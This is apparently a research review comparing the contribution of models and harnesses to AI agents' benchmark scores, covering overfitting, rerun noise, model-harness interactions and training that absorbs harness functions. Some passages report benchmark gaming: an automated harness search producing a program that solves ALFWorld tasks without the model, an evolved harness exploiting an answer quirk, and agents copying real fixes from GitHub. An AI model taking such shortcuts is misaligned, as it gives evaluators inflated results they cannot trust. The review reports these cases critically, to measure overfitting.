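A harness tuned on a benchmark may learn the benchmark's quirks. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) broke down the gains from 25 automatic harness searches that used Meta-Harness and two similar methods. They disabled any shortcuts they found in the new harness and counted the resulting drop in score as overfitting. They also gave the original harness as much computation as the new one to see how much of the gain that alone would produce. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of it on average and extra computation for 14%. At most the remaining third could reflect a generally better harness.

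Some of the shortcuts were blatant. For ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Meta-Harness wrote a 503-line program that completed every search task without calling the model. In a multiple-choice mathematics test, many questions included the option that another choice was correct but a stronger result could be proved. This option was right every time it appeared in the search set. On new questions, one evolved harness correctly answered all 53 that contained the option, but only 22 of the 71 that did not. Testing on new questions from the same benchmark would not expose this kind of shortcut, because they share the flaw.

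The results were more encouraging on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software. The search raised one Qwen model's score by 33.3 points, and Ding and colleagues could attribute only 6% of the gain to extra computation and none to overfitting. But two other Qwen models did worse on new tasks with their evolved harnesses than with the originals, and a search found no improvement for Claude Opus 4.8.

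Computation also matters because searching for a better harness uses a lot of it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared such searches with two simpler uses of the same budget, sampling several answers and having the model revise one answer repeatedly. According to *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026), the searches did not consistently outperform these simpler methods. Some searches end up with a form of sampling themselves. In one run reported in *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), several of Claude Opus 5's revisions to a document-research agent mainly raised the number of parallel attempts, from three up to six.

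Searching for a better harness tends to help less when the starting harness is already good. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for AI assistants, Ursekar and colleagues found that searches closed an average of 31% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score when they began with a harness that did not work, and 2% when they began with a good one. The pattern was nearly the same on command-line tasks. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), two runs of Meta-Harness on a related benchmark, GAIA2, scored 51.5% and 51.2%, about the same as the default agent. AutoSaddler's own search method gained at least 7 points on GAIA2, so there was room for improvement.

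Even a real gain may not extend the range of problems a model can solve. Kim, Seo and colleagues compared a 20-billion-parameter model in an optimised harness with a 120-billion-parameter model in a plain one at predicting criminal charges. With one attempt per case, the smaller model led by 16 points. When they allowed 64 attempts and counted a case as solved if any attempt succeeded, it trailed by 4 points. The harness had mostly made the smaller model more consistent on cases it could already solve occasionally. That is more useful to someone who wants one dependable answer than to a researcher who needs to solve a problem the model has never solved. A harness can sometimes make such a problem solvable by supplying missing evidence, as it did with the *Blow Out* question.

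In some tasks, the model's behavior prevents a harness from helping. When Kim, Lee and colleagues tested the 2-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, about 96% of its answers ran past the length limit. Harness search, which included length caps and a step to recover a final answer, reached only 0.42% accuracy. Training the weights reached 15.42%, largely because the model learned to finish its answers. Alternating short periods of training with short harness searches reached 24.79%, as harness changes that had barely helped the original model became useful after a little training.

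## How much of an agent's score comes from the model and how much from the harness?

An agent needs both a model and a harness to score anything, so there is no exact way to divide its score between them. Experiments that change only one of the two have produced conflicting results. In some, a new harness nearly doubled a model's score, and in others it made no more difference than running the same agent again.

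### Comparisons with large harness effects

One of the largest gaps between harnesses was on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce results from scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Its developers had built a standard harness, CORE-Agent, to compare models on equal terms. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code. The Claude Code score later rose to 95% because of corrections to the grading, not because of the harness.

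The same switch from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62%, but it lowered Opus 4.1 by almost 10 points. Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent, higher than the newer Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.5 scored higher with Claude Code. Kapoor was unsure why the switch affected the models differently. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

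Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that when leading models have similar abilities, the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks. They cite a public leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, where Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models in the standard harness were only 4.9 points apart. They also ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice for each combination. Changing the harness moved the score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5.0.

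The study's design favoured that result. The researchers chose the three models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, and the weakest harness had no retries, no verification and no way to shorten a long history. The differences between harnesses shrink when that one is excluded. Moving from the middle harness to the best one added 9.0 points for GLM-5.1, 5.0 for GPT-5.4 and only 1.5 for Kimi K2.6.

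*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Five models attempted 139 GAIA questions up to three times each in three harnesses. One harness was ReAct, the basic loop of reasoning and acting. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a full plan before carrying it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap was the largest in the study. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was 6 points.

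The 28-point figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault involving Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages. The fault mostly affected the two more elaborate harnesses, and counting those runs as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. The true effect may lie in between, since the excluded runs may have involved harder questions that needed more browsing. ReAct also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The other two harnesses had identical tools, and Opus did clearly better in both than in ReAct, so the difference in tools could explain much of the gap.

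*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that the first version of Harness-Bench found a 23.8-point spread across six harnesses. The latest version, described in *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), is larger and shows mostly smaller gaps. It tests seven harnesses on 300 work tasks, using software that checks the finished files and gives partial credit. On the 274 tasks that all ten models attempted, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the models. For the tenth, a small open-weight model called Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in the Goose harness to 65.1 in OpenCode.

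One harness, Nanobot, accounts for much of the remaining spread. It scored lowest with six of the ten models, and without it, the scores of the three GPT-5.6 models each vary by only 2.6 to 3.3 points across harnesses. The effect of changing models depends just as much on which models are compared. Eight of the ten run on their developers' servers, and within a single harness their scores vary by 4.8 to 11.6 points, about as much as the score of any one of the eight varies across harnesses.

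### Comparisons with small harness effects

In February 2026, the research organisation METR tested whether commercial coding harnesses would outperform its own. METR measures agents by their time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that they complete with a 50% success rate. It compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a harness in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before the agent takes one.

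METR then drew thousands of random samples from its results to see how often each harness did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. However, the tests ran without a human user, which may put products designed for conversation at a disadvantage. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although no user was there to reply.

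*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in five harnesses on 150 tasks that involved sorting scattered notes and documents into folders. Averaged over the models, the effect of a harness ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points on a 100-point scale, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. Seven of the nine models varied by at most 2.3 points across harnesses, and none varied by more than 5.3. However, the span between models would be about 16 points without GPT-6.1 Sol, which finished 10.8 points ahead of the next best. The harnesses also had little room to differ, because the tasks consist of reading and moving a few dozen small files.

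*Agents' Last Exam* shows a similar imbalance on professional work. Scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Liu and Han, who report these figures, note that they come mostly from single runs, so some of the 4.9 points may be chance.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used much longer tasks, giving agents 2 to 12 hours to improve a model, an algorithm or some other software. It tested three models, each in Claude Code, OpenCode and its own developer's harness, with three attempts at each of 36 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing the harness moved a model's best-of-three score by at most 0.035, and switching from Claude Code raised a model's average score by at most 0.055. The three models finished in the same order every time. By comparison, the average scores of seven models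 in Claude Code differed by up to 0.237.

Kimi-K2.7-Code had the largest rise in average score, 0.055, when run in its own harness. Its best results hardly changed, so the harness seems to have made the model more consistent without extending what it could do. Optimised harnesses had a similar effect on some of the smaller models in the previous section.

### Reruns as the yardstick

Several of these experiments ran most combinations of model and harness only once, so it's unclear how much of a gap in their scores is due to chance. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which an unchanged agent's scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 6 points across ten runs.

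They based their own comparison on reruns, covering seven models, from small open-weight ones to Claude Opus 5.5, and three harnesses that programmers use: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent is close to the minimal harness H₀ described earlier, since it gives the model only a shell and doesn't manage the context. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted 447 others.

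The agents had no internet access beyond their connection to the model. In early trials with access, agents running DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the real fix on GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those results.

The table below shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each agent solved. Multiple numbers in a cell are from separate runs of the same agent.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
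|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

Each of the three harnesses came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A single run can mislead. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but all three harnesses solved 24 in the second.

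The larger task set puts tighter limits on the difference between harnesses. Averaged over four models, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). For single models, the 90% intervals exclude a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons. The other four involve OpenCode with one of the two Qwen models.

Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail, or the reverse, between two runs. On the hardest 45 tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of the outcomes, as did a different harness, while a different model changed 26%. They also found no sign that each harness reliably solved its own set of tasks. In 12 cases with the two Qwen models, exactly one of a pair of harnesses solved a given task in each run, but it was the same harness both times in only 5 of them. Agents edited much the same files after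 a change of harness as after a rerun, whereas a different model more often edited different ones.

The exceptions pointed in opposite directions. In one, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set. The probable cause is a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached this limit. OpenCode did not, so 34 of its attempts ended there, and 33 of those failed. Tests of this explanation had mixed results. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which was not statistically significant, and adding Claude Code's prompt to continue made no detectable difference.

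With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode instead led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks over two runs, but the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A result for one model may therefore not hold for another model, or even for other tasks from the same benchmark.

Cost varied more across harnesses than scores. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much per attempt as the cheapest. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, but the extra spending did not detectably increase the number of tasks solved. With Opus 5.5, the harnesses' costs per attempt were within 10% of each other.

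Part of the reason is how much text each harness resends with every call. Instructions and tool definitions alone take about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But the harness that starts with the least text can use the most tokens overall. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and its history grew with each step.

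These models scored little or no higher on these tasks with Claude Code than with just a shell and a loop. Claude Code may help more on tasks other than bug fixing. Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of the larger task set in every harness, which left little room for improvement. No harness consistently scored highest on two further benchmarks, on spreadsheets and data analysis, but Liu and Han ran them with only one model.

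### How many tasks a comparison needs

A small experiment can miss a real difference. An experiment's statistical power is its probability of detecting a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

When two harnesses attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree help to show which is better. Suppose they disagree on *d* tasks and neither is really better. The chance that all *d* go to the same harness is

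2 × (1/2)ᵈ.

If two harnesses are equally good, the probability that one of them wins every task on which they disagree is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six. Under the usual 5% threshold for significance, a harness therefore needs at least six wins, even if it loses none. Liu and Han found that two harnesses disagreed on about 14% of tasks, or roughly 6 out of 45. Even if the better harness won every disagreement, an experiment with 45 tasks would detect its advantage only 62% of the time, because the other runs would produce fewer than six disagreements.

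For larger task sets, chance alone gives the difference between two runs' scores a standard deviation of about √(*f*/*n*), where *n* is the number of tasks and *f* is the share on which the runs disagree. A real difference must be about 2.8 times that size for an experiment to detect it 80% of the time. If *f* is 14%, the difference must be about 10 points with 100 tasks and 5 points with 445.

By this standard, noise cannot explain the largest gaps. Opus 4.5's 36-point gain on CORE-Bench is far too big, and Starace's 28-point gap is based on repeated attempts at 86 questions. Noise may explain much of the moderate gaps, especially when a study compares its best and worst harnesses, because that selects the luckiest and unluckiest runs. If seven equally good harnesses each ran once on 274 tasks, with as much noise as Liu and Han observed, the best and worst scores would typically differ by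 about 4 points. The smallest gaps in Harness-Bench are around 5 points, and Yao and colleagues ran each combination once. They gave partial credit, which probably makes scores steadier than pass-or-fail grading, so chance may contribute less than this estimate suggests.

Average scores over many tasks can be steady even when scores on individual tasks vary. Ou and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex three times with identical settings. The three average scores were within 0.4 points of each other, but scores on individual tasks changed by an average of 5.9 points between runs. Most of the harness effects that Ou and colleagues report are small enough to be due to chance.

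Even with a large task set, a single run can suggest a harness effect that the combined runs don't support. In Liu and Han's first run of 445 tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

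### Adapters, baselines and tasks

An agent's harness connects to a benchmark's test environment through software called an adapter, so a low score can come from a bad adapter rather than a bad harness. Liu and Han cite Claw-SWE-bench, which compared five harnesses running the same model and found a spread of 27.4 points between their scores. One harness in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one, a difference about twice the spread between harnesses.

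Smaller faults in the harness or scoring code can also affect scores. OpenCode normally downloads its search program when it first needs it, which fails without internet access. Without the program, OpenCode scored 11 points lower on the hardest tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, although a gap of that size on 45 tasks could be chance. Liu and Han installed the program in advance for their main results. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs.

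A weak baseline may explain the sharpest contradiction between these studies. Kapoor and METR both tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Kapoor found that its score on CORE-Bench nearly doubled, while METR found no gain on different tasks. The two also compared Claude Code with different harnesses. METR used a plain loop, and the CORE-Bench team used CORE-Agent, a harness with detailed instructions that the team had developed with weaker models. If a plain loop doesn't hold Opus 4.5 back, the CORE-Bench gap may reflect CORE-Agent's faults more than Claude Code's strengths. Running Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in METR's plain loop would test this.

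Task length explains less about how much the harness matters than the earlier arithmetic on errors in long tasks suggests. METR found no significant effect from the harness on a test suite that includes long tasks, and Li, Yang and colleagues found small effects on tasks that lasted up to twelve hours.

It probably matters more whether a task needs something that only some of the harnesses provide. GAIA questions can require web research, and Starace's harnesses had different tools for it. For fixing bugs, a shell is nearly enough. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and 37 of the hardest tasks in two runs, compared with 35 or 36 before. Scores on tasks with images can depend far more on the harness. On Harness-Bench's 26 multimodal tasks, which include inputs or outputs other than text, Kimi-K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in a harness called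 OpenClaw, though 26 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

### When a model and a harness suit each other

Even a fair comparison can give different answers for different models, because a harness may suit one and not another. Statisticians call this an interaction. Yao and colleagues measure it by comparing the score of a pairing with the score that the averages would predict:

interaction = pairing's score − model's average − harness's average + overall average.

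On the 274 general tasks, Kimi-K3 averages 66.0 over the seven harnesses, Claude Code averages 65.9 over the ten models, and the overall average is 65.0. If the model and harness effects added up, Kimi-K3 in Claude Code would score about 67. It scored 60, so the interaction is −7 points.

Because models and harnesses interact, two studies can reach opposite conclusions and both be right. If a harness helps some models and hurts others, its average effect can be near zero while the choice of harness still matters a great deal to someone who uses only one model. Ou and colleagues emphasise averages across models, and Starace emphasises the largest gap within a single model.

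*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, a much simpler harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT-6 Astra solved 38. With one counted run per combination, the five-task gap in OpenHands could be chance, but Claude's drop from 36 to 19 is much too large for that. Models also did not always score highest in their own developer's harness. Claude did best in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra did not do best in Codex on any of them.

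Some possible reasons appear in the logs. PI sets no default time limit on shell commands, so a command that hangs can use up the agent's remaining time for the task. GPT-6 Astra avoids much of this trouble by setting its own limits on most of its commands in PI. Kimi K3 set none in one image-editing task, where its script hung and the run ended with no output. When a similar script hung in openJiuwen, another of the harnesses, the harness returned a timeout error after five minutes, and Kimi then diagnosed the problem and completed the task.

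OpenHands ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action. This rule stopped 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi kept sending edit commands that lacked required text. Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points. The comparison may favor openJiuwen, because Li, Zhou and colleagues assembled that agent themselves from a framework's components. On two of the benchmarks, they also had it show the model how much time remained, a feature they did not add to the other harnesses.

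*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability across 52,168 runs, in which harness rankings changed with both the model and the benchmark. It distinguishes runs that finish normally with the wrong answer from runs that crash or produce something the grader cannot use. For the same model, the harness that solves the most tasks may not be the one that most often finishes properly. OpenCode did best overall across the models in this study but had the largest deficit in Liu and Han's.

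Choosing a separate harness for each model seems to bring only a modest gain once a developer has avoided bad pairings. In the Harness-Bench results, using each model's best harness raises the average score by about 1 point over using OpenCode for every model. Yao and colleagues also chose harnesses on one set of tasks and tested those choices on another. Compared with using a single shared harness, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points.

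## Does the harness matter less as models improve?

Testing whether a harness's contribution shrinks over time requires running models from several generations in both a minimal harness and a good one. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came close to this test in *Beyond the Model*. They ran each of five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, ranging from weak to strong, in both the minimal mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a much fuller harness.

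The tasks came from three benchmarks. In SWE-bench Pro, agents repair faults in existing software. In ProgramBench, they get a working program that they can run but not read, and must write their own version from scratch. In GitTaskBench, they use an existing code repository to complete open-ended tasks. To save money, Hu and colleagues randomly sampled 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 70 from ProgramBench. They used all 54 GitTaskBench tasks.

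### Repairing software and writing it

On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6.0 points with Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, however, OpenCode helped those in the middle of the range most. It barely helped DeepSeek-R1 and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't make use of a complex harness, while a strong one can solve most of the same tasks without it.

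The Qwen lead fell by 3.3 points, which is not much more than chance could produce. If two runs disagree on 14% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's experiments, the difference between their scores on 300 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The change from one such difference to another has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. But the lead narrowed fairly smoothly across the five models, which is better evidence of a real decline than the two endpoints alone.

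On the open-ended tasks, the stronger models gained more from the harness. On ProgramBench, only the newest model in each family, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, the gains began with Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1. Hu and colleagues later ran the two newest models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, where OpenCode led by 8.8 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On repair tasks, OpenCode had improved DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by only 0.6 points.

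One possible reason is that the jobs differ in size. A repair usually changes a few functions, while a ProgramBench solution can run to tens of thousands of lines. Based on the earlier arithmetic on step reliability, better models still seem to need help on longer jobs. Another possible reason is that developers have probably trained recent models heavily on tasks like those in SWE-bench. If so, the lead on repairs shrank because models had practiced that kind of work, and it may not shrink on work that labs have not yet trained for.

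The experiment's comparison between generations is limited because every model ran in the same 2026 version of OpenCode, which its developers built with recent models in mind. Older models might have gained more from a harness of their own time. Hu and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have left more for the harness to do.

### The parts that helped strong models

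To find out where the ProgramBench gains came from, Hu and colleagues built NanoHarness, a version of mini-SWE-agent with parts they could switch on separately. The table shows how many points some of these parts added to mini-SWE-agent's score, which was 42.9 with Qwen3.7-Max and 45.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| File tools only | +4.6 | +3.5 |
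| Task-specific subagents only | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Context compression only | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| NanoHarness with all parts | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| OpenCode | +8.8 | +7.3 |
| Claude Code | +9.5 | +7.6 |

The file tools let the agent read, write, edit and find files without shell commands. The task-specific subagents studied how the original program behaved, compared its output with the new program's, and reviewed the work before submission. General subagents, with roles such as requirements analysis and defect repair, lowered both models' scores. A to-do list brought small gains, as did written guides the agent could load when needed, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained more from the guides.

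Context compression cut the text the models read by 54% and 77%, but it probably removed requirements and debugging details that they still needed. The agents also stopped much sooner, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average run falling from 142 steps to 54.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from better-directed exploration. When mini-SWE-agent had to reproduce jq, a program for processing data, it ran the original 133 times and its own version passed 25% of the tests. NanoHarness ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. With calcurse, a calendar program, mini-SWE-agent explored too little. It ran the original only 3 times and passed 62% of the tests, while NanoHarness ran it 45 times and passed 75%.

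These results show that a harness can still help strong models, but the most useful subagents had jobs designed for this benchmark. Comparing a new program with a working original is an excellent check, but most software projects don't have an original to compare against.

### Narrowing gaps on public leaderboards

Guo and colleagues compiled published SWE-bench Verified scores up to June 2026, which cover more model generations than any single experiment. The gap between a model's scores with its best and worst harnesses was 20.0 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4. The gap for the last Claude group was 7.7 points, but the lowest score in that group belongs to Opus 4 and the highest to Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.5 alone, the gap is about 4 points.

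The list of harnesses also changes from model to model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has six entries and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has three. A larger group usually has a wider range. Some entries come from the companies themselves and use harnesses that outsiders can't inspect.

Hu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing the same harnesses on successive models. OpenHands' lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4. Between the same two models, the lead of SWE-agent, the larger harness that mini-SWE-agent is named after, fell from 9.6 points to 4.1. A third harness, with shell and editing tools, led mini-SWE-agent by 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.

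Some of this narrowing is inevitable, because a model that already solves most tasks has fewer left to solve. A fairer measure is the share of mini-SWE-agent's failures that the fuller harness eliminates. For OpenHands, this share fell from 29% to 16%, so the harness did help less. For the harness with shell and editing tools, it stayed much steadier, at 22%, 21% and 17%.

Scores from different harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0 show little sign of converging as models improve. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results in at least three harnesses, and the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. The gap was 15.7 points for GPT-5 and 13.7 for the later GPT-5.3-Codex. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% in a harness called TongAgents. But anyone can submit to this leaderboard, and developers can use the benchmark's own tasks to search for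 a better harness, as Lee and colleagues did to get Claude Opus 4.6's best score.

Other studies disagree about the direction of the trend. For example, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the prediction failed. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, show that the choice of comparison can easily create a trend. They ran five harnesses on four small models, with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. One harness required a reply format that none of the models could follow, so its scores stayed near zero while the other harnesses' scores rose with model size, which made the gap appear to grow. At the top of the size range, two harnesses scored perfectly on 8 of the 18 tasks, which made the gap between them appear to shrink. Wang and Huang concluded that their data could not settle the question.

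### Thirty-five releases with one model

If harness engineering steadily improves performance, newer versions of a harness should do better with the same model. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* using Qwen Code, a coding agent that had averaged ten releases a week. They ran 35 successive releases with the same unchanged Qwen model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each task twice.

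The agent solved 30.5% of tasks on average, with no significant trend from earlier to later releases (rank correlation 0.208, p = 0.231). One of the earliest releases had the best score, 39%. Tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. Later releases sent the model longer instructions and took 18% more turns, and each turn resent the whole conversation.

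Sometimes a single update accounted for much of the extra token use. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of tasks, but it used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how tool results reached the model. The changes passed all the automated tests, which checked whether the code worked but not how well the agent performed.

With only 50 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. The two runs of each release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks. At that rate, the best and worst of 35 equally good releases would typically differ by about 10 points, and the actual difference was 16. The ten-minute limit on each task may also have lowered the scores of later releases, because they took more turns.

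The result is also compatible with a large harness effect. Ben Sghaier and colleagues did not compare Qwen Code with a minimal harness, and even the first release they tested was a working product. New features may also have suited newer models, which they did not test. They found only that six months of intensive development brought no clear gain in bug fixing for a model the product already supported.

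### How a model absorbs its harness

A harness can also contribute less because labs deliberately train the model to do the harness's work. The simplest way is to record successful runs in a harness and train a model to produce the same outputs. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) did this with planning in *DCAS*. They ran the model GLM-4.7 in Claude Code, asked it to write a plan before each repair, and kept 576 runs that fixed the bug. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on these runs.

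After training, the Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code rose from 42.8% to 52.8% without being asked for a plan. Asking for a plan added 5.4 points before training and 3.0 afterwards. A second version, trained only on the planning part of the runs, scored 53.8% without a planning step and 53.2% with one. The harness's planning step became less useful once the model had learned to work in a planned way, which is what we would expect from absorption.

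Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts. The model tries the same task several times in a harness, and a test marks each attempt as a success (*r* = 1) or a failure (*r* = 0). In a common method called GRPO, each attempt then receives an "advantage" of roughly

*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's results. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. Because the model made those choices with a particular set of tools, it may learn how to solve the task, how to use that harness, or both.

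*Harness-Zero*, a method from Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), aims to keep a harness's benefits after removing the harness. It first searches automatically for a specialised harness for one kind of task. A smaller model then attempts training tasks with only a shell, while a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviews each action before it runs. The reviewer has the specialised harness's guidance but not the answers, and it either approves the action or replaces it with another that uses only the shell. The smaller model trains on the corrected runs and then works without the reviewer or the specialised harness.

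The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, as the percentage of tasks it completed, with a separately trained version for each kind of task.

| Model and harness | Spreadsheets | App tasks | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, shell only | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Original model, specialised harness | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| Trained model, shell only | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |

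The trained model's small lead over the specialised harness could be due to chance, since each result comes from one run on at most 100 test items. But its gain over the original model is large, and it used fewer tokens than the original model did in the specialised harness. It fell short of that harness only in chemistry, where the harness also supplied knowledge about reactions and software for checking molecules. A single model trained on all three kinds of task averaged 35.8%, so combining the skills lost some of the benefit.

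Simple imitation worked badly in the chemistry tests. Training on GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs left the smaller model at 12%, and training on its runs in the specialised harness lowered this to 3%, largely because the model kept calling tools it no longer had. When GPT-5.6 Sol acted as a reviewer without the harness's guidance, the trained model scored 11%. When the reviewer knew the correct answers, nearly all the training runs succeeded, but the trained model scored only 15%. When the reviewer had the guidance but not the answers, the trained model scored 30%.

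This result can be reconciled with that of Gai and colleagues, whose students could not match an elaborate harness unless they were larger or reasoned for longer. Those students had to reproduce a whole search in a single output. Ye and colleagues' model had learned the specialised procedures, but it still had a minimal harness, consisting of a loop and a shell, that let it run code, read the result and try again.

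### What training in one harness costs

A model that learns to work in one harness may do much worse in another. Thangarajah and colleagues took four coding models that other developers had tuned for this kind of work and compared them with the original, untuned models. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved. The tuned models' OpenHands scores were reported by their developers.

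| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, untuned | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model, trained on runs in OpenHands, lost 29 points when moved to mini-SWE-agent, while the untuned model lost 11. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that tuning creates this dependence on the harness, because every tuned model's scores vary more across harnesses than those of the model it was tuned from.

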